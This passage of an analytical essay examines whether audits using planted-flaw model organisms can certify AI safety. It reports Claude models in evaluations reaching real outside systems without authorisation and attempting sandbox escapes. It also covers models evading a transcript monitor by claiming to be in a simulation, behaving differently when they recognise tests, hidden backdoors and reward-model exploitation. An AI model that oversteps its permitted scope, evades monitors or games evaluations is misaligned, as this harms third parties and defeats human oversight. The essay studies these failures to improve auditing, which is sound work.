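A small team of independent researchers found similar leaks in many public model organisms beyond AuditBench, including ones with backdoors. They reported this in a 2026 paper, which they summarised in a comment on the Arcadia Alignment note. They had each model organism complete many short openings, then looked for completions to which it assigned a much higher probability than a trusted reference model did. The top 10 or 100 completions very often included text that revealed the planted behaviour, and sometimes a training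 example word for word.

The team also reports that an auditor with this tool detects 73% of AuditBench's flaws on average. That would beat the 58.0% that AuditBench reports for its own best tool, but much of the gain could come from leaked training data. The researchers warn that leakage may lead people to misjudge auditing tools, since they don't expect future deceptive models to leak like this. Their method could in principle also reveal a strong natural habit, because it looks for anything to which the model assigns unusually high probability, but their summary reports no test on a natural flaw.

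Leakage also helped AuditBench's agent find the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. The model invented users from Anthropic, and Sheshadri and colleagues explain that these users revealed its training distribution. A model that had picked up the same favouritism from scattered examples might not invent such users.

### Damage that has nothing to do with the flaw

Arcadia Alignment argues more broadly that planting a flaw often damages the rest of the model. It tested models from AuditBench, models trained to play characters, and models trained on narrow harmful data. Most did about as well as their originals on a general knowledge test, but many followed instructions less well, predicted ordinary web text less accurately, and were much less consistent about which outcomes they preferred. One AuditBench model, built on a Qwen model that reasons before answering, used its reasoning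 format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100%.

Such damage could bias a test in either direction. An auditor might notice that something is wrong with a model and look harder, or waste effort on oddities unrelated to the planted flaw. A treatment might also work differently on a damaged model than on an undamaged one.

Abhay Sheshadri, AuditBench's first author, replied to the note that his team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new chat format, which probably explains the broken reasoning, and that AuditBench's main results come from Llama models. Another commenter thought most of the note's remaining evidence was weak, because fine-tuned chat models often predict web text less well, and a model trained to be poetic or flattering can be expected to follow precise instructions less closely. This commenter thought the models were simply worse assistants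 whose quirks are too conspicuous for a test of auditing.

These replies answer much of the charge of general damage, but not the evidence of leakage. The second commenter agrees that conspicuous quirks are a problem for auditing tests. Arcadia's 15.2% also comes from the little-used Qwen models, so it is weak evidence about the Llama models behind AuditBench's published scores. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of their corrected models, which kept 95.4% of the original's performance on instruction-following tests. The models sometimes invented facts or wandered off topic, but the team did not find the gross damage that Arcadia describes.

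### The same behaviour with different detection rates

AuditBench's success rates varied with how its team had trained each flaw into the model, but the team didn't match the models for how strongly they showed their flaws, so a lower rate could mean only that the flaw was weaker. *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026, revised October 2026) reports an experiment that controls for the strength of the flaw.

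The researchers built 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods. Six fine-tune a finished model on demonstrations, synthetic documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, repeats a stage of the original training of OLMo 2, an open model, after changing or adding less than 2.5% of the data to instill the quirk.

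For each quirk, the researchers adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often when it was relevant. The rates were roughly 30% for baking, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. The team also used these models as teachers to make 96 distilled variants. Each variant was a student model trained on text from a teacher with a different architecture.

The table shows average results for an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

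| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods together | 41.1% |
| Quirk mixed into an original training stage | 10.8% |
| Distilled from any trained teacher | 16.3% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

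The tool's miss rate was about 59% for the trained models and 84% for the distilled ones, although the two groups behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning data written to plant a quirk has an unnatural style that the tool can detect. A distilled model is trained only on its teacher's ordinary answers, in which the quirk sometimes appears.

The ranking of training methods by how hard they made quirks to find rarely carried over from one quirk, tool or base model to another, which makes such differences hard for a benchmark to correct for. The main exception was the method that altered an original training stage, which usually gave detection rates among the lowest. Random variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences, because shuffling the training data had little effect, though the team checked this only for the baking quirk.

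The results also cast doubt on dilution as a remedy. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, adding unrelated data substantially lowered the oracle's success rate twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. One possible reason for the conflict with Minder and colleagues is that this team kept the quirk's strength constant. In the earlier experiments, dilution sometimes weakened the false beliefs as well as the traces, so weaker beliefs may explain part of the drop in detection.

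All the models in *The Model Organism Lottery* had about a billion parameters, and the quirks were much simpler than deception. Even the most realistic quirks were planted, so the experiment can't show whether natural flaws would fall between 5.6% and 41.1%, or where in that range. But it does show that matching the behaviour is not enough to justify the linking assumption.

### Four incidents that audits did not predict

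For staged situations, the linking assumption is that a model that behaves well in the tests will behave at least as well in use. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which this assumption had failed and Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

All four incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. In each evaluation, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. In seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours, four different models went beyond the exercise and acted against real systems, so situations the testers had planted had real consequences.

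The models gave different reasons for continuing. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly said it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped once it realised its mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command to do so didn't work.

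Anthropic identifies two flaws in this behaviour, recklessness and reasoning biased towards continuing the task. It had previously reported milder forms of both, but its pre-release audits did not reveal how severe the problem was. None of its tests had combined a cybersecurity task that could not be solved within its permitted scope with mixed signs of whether the environment was real.

Anthropic also had to choose between two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had trained in a few environments designed to teach it to respect boundaries. The version without that training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out those environments a mistake that probably made the model less aligned. The tests had favored the other version,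 but by too little to change the decision.

Small details of a situation can change the result. Anthropic's researchers replayed part of the Opus 4.7 transcript, and the model acted against the real company in about 69% of the reruns. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years left the rate at about 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and in most of those reruns the model read without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero, so an audit that included one would have found no failures.

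Nobody planted these flaws, and their origins look quite different from a fine-tuning dataset. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement-learning episodes, the model had justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was simulated. In contrast, half of the conversations used to plant a flaw in an AuditBench model displayed that flaw. Anthropic doesn't know how much the rare episodes contributed, but a tool that relies on a concentrated training signal might have had little to detect.

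The incidents gave Anthropic natural failures to test its methods on. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model's claim to be in a simulation had misled the monitor too. A set of planted cases would have revealed this weakness only if the testers had thought to include a model that argues this way.

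### What the replications measured

Anthropic has since added staged versions of such incidents to its pre-release tests. One sets an exercise that can be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Another sets a coding task that the model can't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment where it works. The table gives the share of each model's runs that included at least one severely harmful action in the first scenario, and the share that included an attempt to leave the sandbox in the second.

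| Model | Severe harm in the exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The first scenario, which Anthropic ran 150 times, clearly distinguishes Mythos 5 from other models, so the company can now reproduce the failure that its earlier audits missed. But testers built the scenario with the incident in mind, so it shows that they can recreate a known failure, which is easier than anticipating an unknown one.

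The two scenarios also rank the other models differently. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 are among the worst three or four in the first scenario and are the best two in the second. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the two scenarios is zero. Some of the differences are too small to trust, but both scenarios are meant to measure willingness to cross boundaries to complete a task. A developer who had built only one of them would have reached different conclusions about which models were safer, depending on which one it was.

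In a third scenario, based on a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, none of the eight models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. This makes the zeros more informative, because it shows that the scenario can draw out the behaviour in at least one model.

Anthropic has several doubts about the rates. An automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would give. Nobody knows how often ordinary use combines an impossible task with unclear permission. Models sometimes concluded, correctly, that the replication was a simulation. The auditor wrote the messages that were supposed to come from people, and a model might have noticed that they read like machine-written text.

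### When a model can recognise a test

That last doubt applies to staged tests in general. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate b_test when it takes a situation for a test and at rate b_real when it takes it for real. If it takes a share r of staged situations for tests, the testers will measure a rate of

r × b_test + (1 − r) × b_real.

The same formula applies in deployment, with r replaced by s, the share of real situations that the model mistakes for tests. The formula gives the same rate for planted cases and deployment only if r equals s or the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

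The more familiar worry is that a model behaves well when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 98.9% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. If it never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise, its rate of misbehaviour would be 0.11% in evaluations and 9.5% in deployment, more than 80 times as high. This is close to a worst case, because a model that can spot tests when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not behave differently when it does.

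The replications suggest that the tests may instead exaggerate the danger. Whenever Mythos 5 did severe harm in the first scenario, it had described something about the situation as fake. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it treated the infrastructure as real but the people or bots as actors. The two newer models did severe harm only after stating that the environment was a simulation. If these statements reflect how the models decide, b_test is higher than b_real, unless the models also mistake real situations for simulations. Mythos 5 appeared to make that mistake in the original incident. Anthropic suspects that training encourages it, because many training environments are simulations.

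The models' statements may not reflect how they decide, though. Anthropic said in July that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, but later withdrew that account as too confident. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its talk of a simulation may have been partly an excuse. If so, testers have no reliable way to separate b_test from b_real, because they infer whether a model thinks a situation is real largely from what it writes.

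A model's ability to recognise tests also makes the linking assumption harder to repair. If testers find that their fine-tuning leaves a trace, they can plant flaws differently, and the next model organism won't work to undo the change. But a model that looks for signs of a test can use any cue the testers overlooked, and Anthropic expects this problem to grow as models improve. More tests won't reveal the error if the model recognises them too, because they will also produce good results.

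## When a finite set of tests certifies a whole class

Finite tests can support a claim about a whole class when something connects the tested cases to the rest. In software engineering, the connection is usually an assumption about how artificial bugs relate to real ones, and researchers have checked that assumption on hundreds of real bugs. In a few mathematical settings, the connection is a theorem, which holds even for cases built to fool the tester. Both the assumption and the theorems depend on structure that trained models may not have.

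### Estimating the bugs that remain

In 1972 Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed planting bugs in a program to estimate how many it already contained. Someone adds S bugs without telling the testers. The testers then find s of these seeded bugs and n native ones. If native bugs are as easy to find as seeded ones, the testers have found about the same share of each, s/S, so

estimated native total = n / (s/S) = S·n/s.

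Suppose the testers find 15 of 20 seeded bugs, along with 30 native ones. The estimate is 20 × 30/15 = 40 native bugs, so an estimated 10 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by tagging some and seeing what share of a later catch has tags.

This goes further than the miss rate from an audit benchmark because it estimates how many flaws remain in the product itself. The extra information comes from the 30 native bugs, which the testers could recognise as bugs once they found them.

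The estimate depends on the assumption that seeded and native bugs are equally hard to find, which *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) states as the condition for using the method. If native bugs are half as easy to find, the testers have found 37.5% of them instead of 75%, so the program had 80 native bugs and 50 remain. The testers would have found 15 seeded bugs and 30 native ones in both cases, so they can't tell from their results which estimate is right. Even with equal difficulty, finding 15 of the 20 seeded bugs is compatible with a detection rate from about 51% to 91%, which would put the native total between 33 and 59.

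Evidence from software suggests that planted cases can also lead to overestimates. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, found that bugs seeded by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, in which case Mills's formula overestimates how many bugs remain. However, only one of their programs contained real bugs.

For trained models, the best available comparison suggests that estimates based on planted flaws undercount natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, the activation oracle identified quirks from the most natural training method only about a quarter as often as it identified quirks overall. If an audit found natural flaws a quarter as often as planted ones, the same 30 discoveries would imply 160 natural flaws instead of 40. A developer could estimate the ratio by collecting natural flaws found in other ways and checking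 how many the audit had caught. The collection would still leave out flaws that nobody has noticed.

### Mutation testing and the coupling assumption

Mutation testing plants bugs automatically. A tool makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a plus sign turned into a minus sign. Programmers call the altered copies mutants, and the rules for making them mutation operators. A test suite kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on it than on the original program, and the suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it kills.

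The method relies on the coupling effect, a hypothesis that Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward stated in 1978. It holds that tests sensitive enough to catch all simple errors will also catch more complex ones. This is a weaker assumption than the one behind Mills's formula, because mutants needn't be as hard to find as real bugs as long as the tests that catch the mutants also catch the bugs.

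Just, Jalali and colleagues ran the best-known check on real bugs in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014). They collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants of the repaired code. For each bug, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposed the bug. They counted the bug as coupled if adding the test killed at least one more mutant.

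By this standard, 73% of the bugs were coupled. Part of the agreement came from code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run, because a test that reaches new code will usually kill some mutants there. The mutation score rose in 94% of comparisons where the added test increased coverage, with an average of 28 more mutants killed, and in 59% of those where it didn't, with an average of two more.

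Just and colleagues then examined the 95 uncoupled bugs by hand. Better mutation operators could have imitated 32 of them, including one in which a programmer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. They found no suitable operator for the other 63, about 17% of all the bugs. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm. A tool that makes one small edit at a time is unlikely to reproduce such a mistake. More mutants from the same operators would not have helped with these bugs.

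The 73% also shows only that tests which catch a real bug often kill an extra mutant, while certification depends on whether tests that kill the mutants catch the bug. Another test could kill the same mutant and miss the bug. In a second experiment that came closer to testing this, Just and colleagues generated about 35,000 test suites and, for 194 bugs, compared suites that caught the bug with suites that missed it. For 182 of the bugs, the suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both suites ran. Mutation scores are therefore useful for ranking test suites, but a perfect score would not certify that a program is free of bugs.

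Later studies complicate this picture. Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, applied a stricter standard to 144 real bugs. They counted a mutant as strongly coupled to a bug only if exactly the same tests caught both, for the same reasons. About 10% of the mutants met this standard, and 51% of the bugs had at least one such mutant. But they generated mutants only on the lines that programmers had corrected to fix the bugs, and a tester looking for unknown bugs doesn't know which lines those are.

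Other researchers questioned the correlation between killing mutants and catching bugs, because larger test suites tend to do more of both. Papadakis and colleagues found that the correlation can largely vanish after controlling for suite size, according to Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100,000 tests written by 11 language models and found little sign that suite size explained the correlation. Mutation scores were informative when the models wrote tests for code known to be correct.

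Mutation scores can't be used when the code may already contain the bug, because the procedure starts from tests that pass on the original program and so discards the tests that expose an existing bug. Model organisms have a similar limitation. AuditBench's score, for example, doesn't show whether the investigator would have noticed Llama's own quirks.

Mutation testing has a counterpart for trained models. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared two ways of making mutant models. One alters the data or the training program before training, and the other alters the weights of a trained model. Because training involves chance, they trained every version several times and recorded how often the mutant got each test input wrong when the original got it right. They then compared these frequencies with those for a real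 fault in the same system.

Mutants made before training were significantly more strongly coupled to the real faults and behaved more like them than mutants made by altering finished models. This fits the evidence that how testers plant a flaw affects how well it represents a natural one. Mutants made before training take longer to produce, because each needs its own training run. Ahmed and colleagues cite a tool for altering finished models that is about 61 times as fast as a leading tool that makes mutants before training.

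The real faults in that study were programmers' mistakes in ordinary deep-learning systems, such as bad settings or mislabelled data. None involved a model that conceals a goal. A similar study of alignment audits would need many natural flaws, each with a flawed and a repaired version of the same model. The ten failures that Chen and colleagues reduced in small models might supply some pairs, but benchmarks had already made those failures easy to see, so the pairs would be poor evidence about flaws that are hard to find.

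### Chow's method for finite-state machines

A finite set of tests can settle whether a finite-state machine behaves correctly on every possible input. Such a machine has a limited number of internal states, and its current state and the next input determine its output and next state. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, showed how to construct a finite set of input sequences such that if two of these machines produce the same outputs on that set, they do so on all sequences, however long.

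A turnstile is a small example. When locked, it blocks anyone who pushes, and a coin unlocks it. When unlocked, it returns any coin, and a push lets one person through and locks it again. Trying each of these four transitions once would reveal a wrong output, but a faulty turnstile might give the right output and then move to the wrong state. The tester therefore follows each transition with an input that reveals the new state. One push is enough here, because an unlocked turnstile opens and a locked one doesn't.

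In general, suppose that the known machine has n states and the unknown one has at most m, where m is at least n. Chow's tests consist of every sequence in a set P followed by every sequence in a set Z:

- P contains a sequence that leads to each state of the known machine, and the same sequence extended by each possible input.
- W is a set of sequences that together tell every pair of the known machine's states apart.
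- Z contains every sequence in W, both alone and after every possible run of up to m − n inputs.

For the turnstile, n is 2. If the unknown turnstile also has at most two states, five sequences suffice: push; coin, push; push, push; coin, coin, push; and coin, push, push. If it responds correctly to all five, it will respond correctly to every other sequence.

Suppose the manufacturer has added a hidden third state, so that the turnstile returns a second coin but still lets two people through. This turnstile passes all five tests. If the tester had allowed for three states, Chow's method would have given 11 distinct sequences, one of which is coin, coin, push, push. The faulty turnstile opens twice on that sequence, so it fails.

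The proof is a counting argument. If the unknown machine agrees with the known one on all the tests, the sequences in W divide the unknown machine's states into at least n groups that respond differently. Whenever a group still contains states that behave differently, adding one more input before the sequences in W splits at least one group. The unknown machine has at most m states, so after at most m − n extensions each state is in its own group. The tester can then match the states of the two machines and use P to confirm that every transition leads to the matching state.

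Chow applied the method by hand to three designs, comparing each with its written specification. In all three cases, he assumed that the correct version had as many states as the design.

| System | States | Inputs | Test sequences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics command language | 7 | 18 | About 400 | Eight errors |
| Module of a process control system | 5 | 4 | 48 | One subtle error |
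| Simplified telephone switching module | 11 | 5 | 135 | No errors in the few sequences he checked |

Simpler methods would also have found the errors in the graphics language. Tests that cover every transition, or even every pair of consecutive transitions, could miss the error in the process control module.

The guarantee depends on m, which Chow says has to come from human judgement. Allowing for ten extra states in the process control module would multiply the number of tests by roughly a million. No set of tests could avoid this growth, because a machine with k extra states can misbehave only after one particular sequence of k inputs, and a tester who sees only outputs has to try every such sequence to rule that out. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^20 possible four-token triggers.

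Any program on real hardware has a finite number of states, and so does a language model with a fixed context length and no randomness in its replies. Peleska (2008) points out that this number is far too large for such testing to be practical. Nobody appears to have found a smaller bound that would make Chow's method usable on a large language model. The method also requires the tester to know the correct response to every test sequence, and no specification of aligned behaviour is that complete.

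### The linearity test

A test that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced in 1990 needs no bound on the complexity of the object under test, but it reaches a weaker conclusion. It concerns functions that take a string of n bits and return one bit. Such a function is linear if its output is the XOR of some fixed selection of the input bits. Equivalently, for all strings x and y,

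f(x) XOR f(y) = f(x XOR y).

In each trial, the tester picks x and y at random, evaluates the function f at x, y and x XOR y, and rejects f if f(x XOR y) does not equal f(x) XOR f(y). A linear function always passes.

For other functions, the chance of rejection depends on d, the share of inputs on which the function disagrees with the nearest linear function. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues studied this relationship in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*. Kaufman, Litsyn and Xie, in *Breaking the ε-Soundness Bound of the Linearity Test over GF(2)*, credit them with proving that each trial rejects with probability at least d, and improve the bound for d close to 1/2, its largest possible value.

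Suppose a function is wrong on 10% of its inputs, so d = 0.1. The chance that it passes 30 independent trials is at most 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the tester rejects it with probability at least about 96%. This takes only 90 evaluations, even if the function has 100 input bits and therefore about 10^30 possible inputs.

The proof is short. For each linear function L, let c_L be the share of inputs on which f agrees with L minus the share on which it disagrees. Fourier analysis gives two facts about these numbers. Their squares add up to 1, and a trial accepts f with probability

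1/2 + (1/2) × (the sum of all the cubes c_L³).

The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c_L times the sum of the squares, which equals the largest c_L because the squares sum to 1. The nearest linear function agrees with f on a share 1 − d of the inputs, so the largest c_L is (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d. The acceptance probability is therefore at most 1/2 + (1 − 2d)/2 = 1 − d.

This covers every function, even one designed by an adversary who knows exactly how the test works, because the tester makes the random choices after the adversary has fixed the function. The theorem resembles a security proof in this respect, but unlike the proof about the XOR cipher, it doesn't rely on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard.

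However, passing certifies only that the function is probably close to linear. If someone changes a linear function's output on a single 100-bit input, the tester can detect the change only by happening to query that input. The chance of that in 30 trials is less than 1 in 10^28, so the altered function will almost certainly pass, although it contains the equivalent of a backdoor with one trigger.

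Closeness is also measured over inputs drawn uniformly from all possible strings. Nearly all email-length strings are gibberish, so a program could be right on 99.9% of such strings and wrong on every email anyone has written.

The test works because linearity is a single equation that testers can check on random inputs, and because a function that usually satisfies the equation must be close to one that always does. Testers can similarly check language models for consistency, for instance by asking the same question in different words. But no comparable theorem is known for honesty or the absence of hidden goals, and a model that lies consistently would pass the consistency check.

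### Random self-reducibility

Linear functions have a further property that gets round the problem of the single wrong input. To find the correct value at a chosen input x, pick a random string r and compute

f(r) XOR f(x XOR r).

Each of the two strings is uniformly random on its own, even though x is not. If f differs from a linear function on a fraction d of inputs, both values are correct with probability at least 1 − 2d, and the answer is then correct too. For d = 0.1 that probability is at least 80%, and a majority vote over 15 independent choices of r is right more than 99% of the time. This holds even if x is a backdoor trigger, because the procedure almost never evaluates f at x. A later section examines some proposals that use this idea to remove backdoors from models.

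Theorists call a problem random self-reducible if one can answer any instance of it by answering random instances. A standard example is the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent x, given a prime p, a suitable base g and the value h = g^x modulo p. Suppose a program solves only 1% of random instances. For any h, one can choose a random r and give the program h·g^r, which is a uniformly random instance. Subtracting r from a correct answer gives x, which one can check by computing g^x. Repeating this with a new r each time finds x after 100 attempts on average. So for a fixed p and g, no value of h can be much harder than a typical one.

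Some problems need several random instances for each answer. The permanent of a matrix is computed like the determinant but with every sign positive, and is believed to be extremely hard to calculate for large matrices. To find the permanent of an n × n matrix M modulo a large prime, one picks a random matrix R and has a program compute the permanents of M + R, M + 2R, and so on up to M + (n + 1)R. Each of these matrices is uniformly random. The permanent of M + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so the n + 1 values determine it, including its value at t = 0, which is the permanent of M. For a 20 × 20 matrix, a program that errs on 1% of random matrices would get all 21 values right at least 79% of the time.

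This property turns a random sample into evidence about the worst case. Suppose a solver for a problem with a one-question reduction solves 300 random instances without a failure. The zero-failure bound limits its failure rate on random instances to about 1% with 95% confidence. A tester who puts the randomising step in front of the solver gets the same limit for every instance, including one an adversary chose. The guarantee covers only the combined procedure, because the solver alone may still fail on that instance every time.

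The tester can also generate the random instances exactly as the theorem requires. That avoids the difficulty with natural flaws, which come from a population nobody can list.

An audit with this property would need a way to turn any suspect model into a random member of the planted class, and then to infer the right verdict on the suspect from the verdict on that member. No such method is known. Distillation turns one model into another, but it can make quirks harder to identify, and the student may not keep the teacher's flaw.

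### Ajtai's reduction

Random self-reducibility relates typical instances of a problem to its hardest instances, usually of the same size. In the mid-1990s, the computer scientist Miklós Ajtai proved that random instances of one lattice problem are at least as hard as the worst instances of others. A lattice is a regular grid of points made up of every whole-number combination of a set of basis vectors. Finding a short nonzero vector in a lattice is believed to be hard when there are hundreds of dimensions.

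Ajtai described how to generate random lattices such that anyone who could find short vectors in them could also solve certain approximation problems on every lattice. According to *Lattice-based Cryptography*, even a small probability of success on the random lattices would be enough. Someone who relies on factoring has to assume that the random numbers they use are hard to factor, which doesn't follow from the fact that some numbers are.

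Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi, in *Collision-Free Hashing from Lattice Problems*, give a self-contained sketch of the proof. The central idea is a procedure that uses a solver for random lattices to find short vectors in any given lattice:

1. Build a large slanted box whose edges are vectors of the given lattice, and cut each edge into q equal parts, which divides the box into small cells.
2. Pick many random lattice points in the box, and describe the cell of each point by a list of whole numbers from 0 to q − 1. If the box is large enough, these lists are almost uniformly random, whatever the lattice.
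3. Ask the solver for small whole-number multipliers, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of the lists a multiple of q in every position. This is the same as finding a short vector in a random lattice.
4. Add up the lattice points with the same multipliers, and do the same for the corners of their cells. The corners add up to a lattice vector, because every coordinate is a multiple of q. Subtracting it leaves another lattice vector, made up only of the points' small offsets within their cells, so it is short.

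Repeating the procedure on the new vectors gives shorter and shorter ones, down to a limit that depends on the dimension.

Planting an answer in a test case doesn't have to make the case easy. Ajtai notes in *Generating Hard Instances of the Short Basis Problem* that one can efficiently generate such a random lattice together with a short vector in it. The tester can choose the small multipliers first, fill in all but one of the lists at random, and then set the last list so that the sum comes out right. The tester then knows the answer, but everyone else faces a problem that is hard if the worst-case problems are hard.

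The hardness of the worst-case lattice problems is still an assumption, like those behind other cryptography. Such reductions are also rare. Cai and Cusick (1999) point out that random instances of a number of NP-hard problems are known to be easier than the worst ones. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. In *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005) studied non-adaptive reductions, a broad type whose questions don't depend on earlier answers. They showed that these reductions can't base average-case hardness in NP on the worst-case hardness of an NP-complete problem, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

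A reduction like Ajtai's would be even more useful for audits than for encryption. If someone proved one for hidden flaws, auditors could turn an audit that succeeded on random planted models into one that succeeded on every flawed model in some much larger class. Ajtai's proof works because every lattice produces nearly the same random lists when sampled coarsely enough. Nobody has found a description of flawed models that makes them all look alike in this way while preserving the information an auditor needs.

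## What deliberately hard cases add

No theorem connects planted flaws to flaws in general, but testers would not need one if they could build a case harder than any that ordinary training produces. A method that caught the flaw in that case should also catch the flaws in easier cases. This is the main argument for training models specifically to defeat an audit.

### The argument from a harder case

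Write m(x) for the chance that a given method misses the flaw in model x. The argument needs a planted model h such that

m(x) ≤ m(h) for every naturally flawed model x.

If testers then measure m(h) and find that it is small, the method's miss rate is small for every natural flaw.

This assumption is stronger than the earlier one about resemblance, which compared only average miss rates, but it means testers no longer need a sample of flaws. Repeated runs on AuditBench's models revealed little about models outside the benchmark, whereas here repeated runs on one model would be enough. If an automated audit caught h in all of 300 independent runs, its miss rate on h would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. Under this assumption, the same bound would apply to its miss rate on every natural flaw.

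Engineers reason this way when they test a bridge. If it holds 100 tonnes, they trust it with 60 tonnes in the same place. This works because loads in one place can be ranked on a single scale. The argument about audits works only if flaws can be ranked by difficulty in the same way.

If they do, a failure on an easy case is also informative, because the method should fail on harder cases too. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their three saboteurs to hide. The automated agent's report and scores still exposed only one of them, and a human had to find the other two by reading individual transcripts. The agent had recorded clear evidence against both, but lost it when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The team thinks the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison models had been as well behaved as Anthropic's released model. Even so, the result gives little reason to trust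 the agent, working alone, to catch a saboteur that hides.

### Ward's division of model organisms

Ward (2026), in *Three types of model organism*, sorts model organisms by what researchers want to learn from them:

- Worst-case model organisms make a problem as hard as possible, to stress-test a method. Ward's examples include sleeper agents and password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password.
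- Natural model organisms come from a realistic training process, sometimes with a small change, and show how a flaw could arise. One example is a model that becomes broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.
- Constructed model organisms have the feared flaw because researchers trained for it directly, by whatever means worked. Researchers use them to study how such a model behaves, so they needn't be hard to catch.

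Only the worst-case type of model organism is meant to support the argument from a harder case. Ward writes that the hope is for bad behaviour to be "strictly harder" to prevent in the model organism than in the real model. A commenter agreed that this was a hope, but said that relying on it was a bad approach to security, and that a model organism can show that a failure mode exists but can never prove that one doesn't. Ward answered that testers should have good reason to believe their case is harder, not just hope that it is.

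That answer addresses the charge of wishful thinking, but Ward doesn't explain how to recognise a good reason. Without a good reason, the commenter's logical point still holds.

Researchers disagree about which model organisms belong in the worst-case group. Ward includes AuditBench's models. *on model organisms 1*, a post by a researcher at Arcadia Impact, compares them to mice bred to develop a disease and proposes a separate class for worst-case models. AuditBench's results fit the second view better. Its team trained the models not to confess, but on half of them, one tool still found the flaw in more than four fifths of runs. A team trying to make the audit as hard as possible would have replaced those models.

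### Hard for one tool and easy for another

A deeper problem with the argument is that how hard a model is depends on the method. Sleeper agents were a hard case for the safety training of their time, but a probe built from two short texts detected them almost perfectly.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a more detailed example, a model that Anthropic built for an auditing game and that other researchers later copied. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, another AI that scores their answers in place of a human. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited the other five too, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high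 scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit this aim.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. Before the model was trained not to confess, an automated questioner could get it to reveal its aim. Afterwards, it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the aim. Two less direct ways of prompting had drawn information about the biases from Anthropic's original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they got almost nothing from the copy. The copy is therefore the harder case for anyone relying on prompts.

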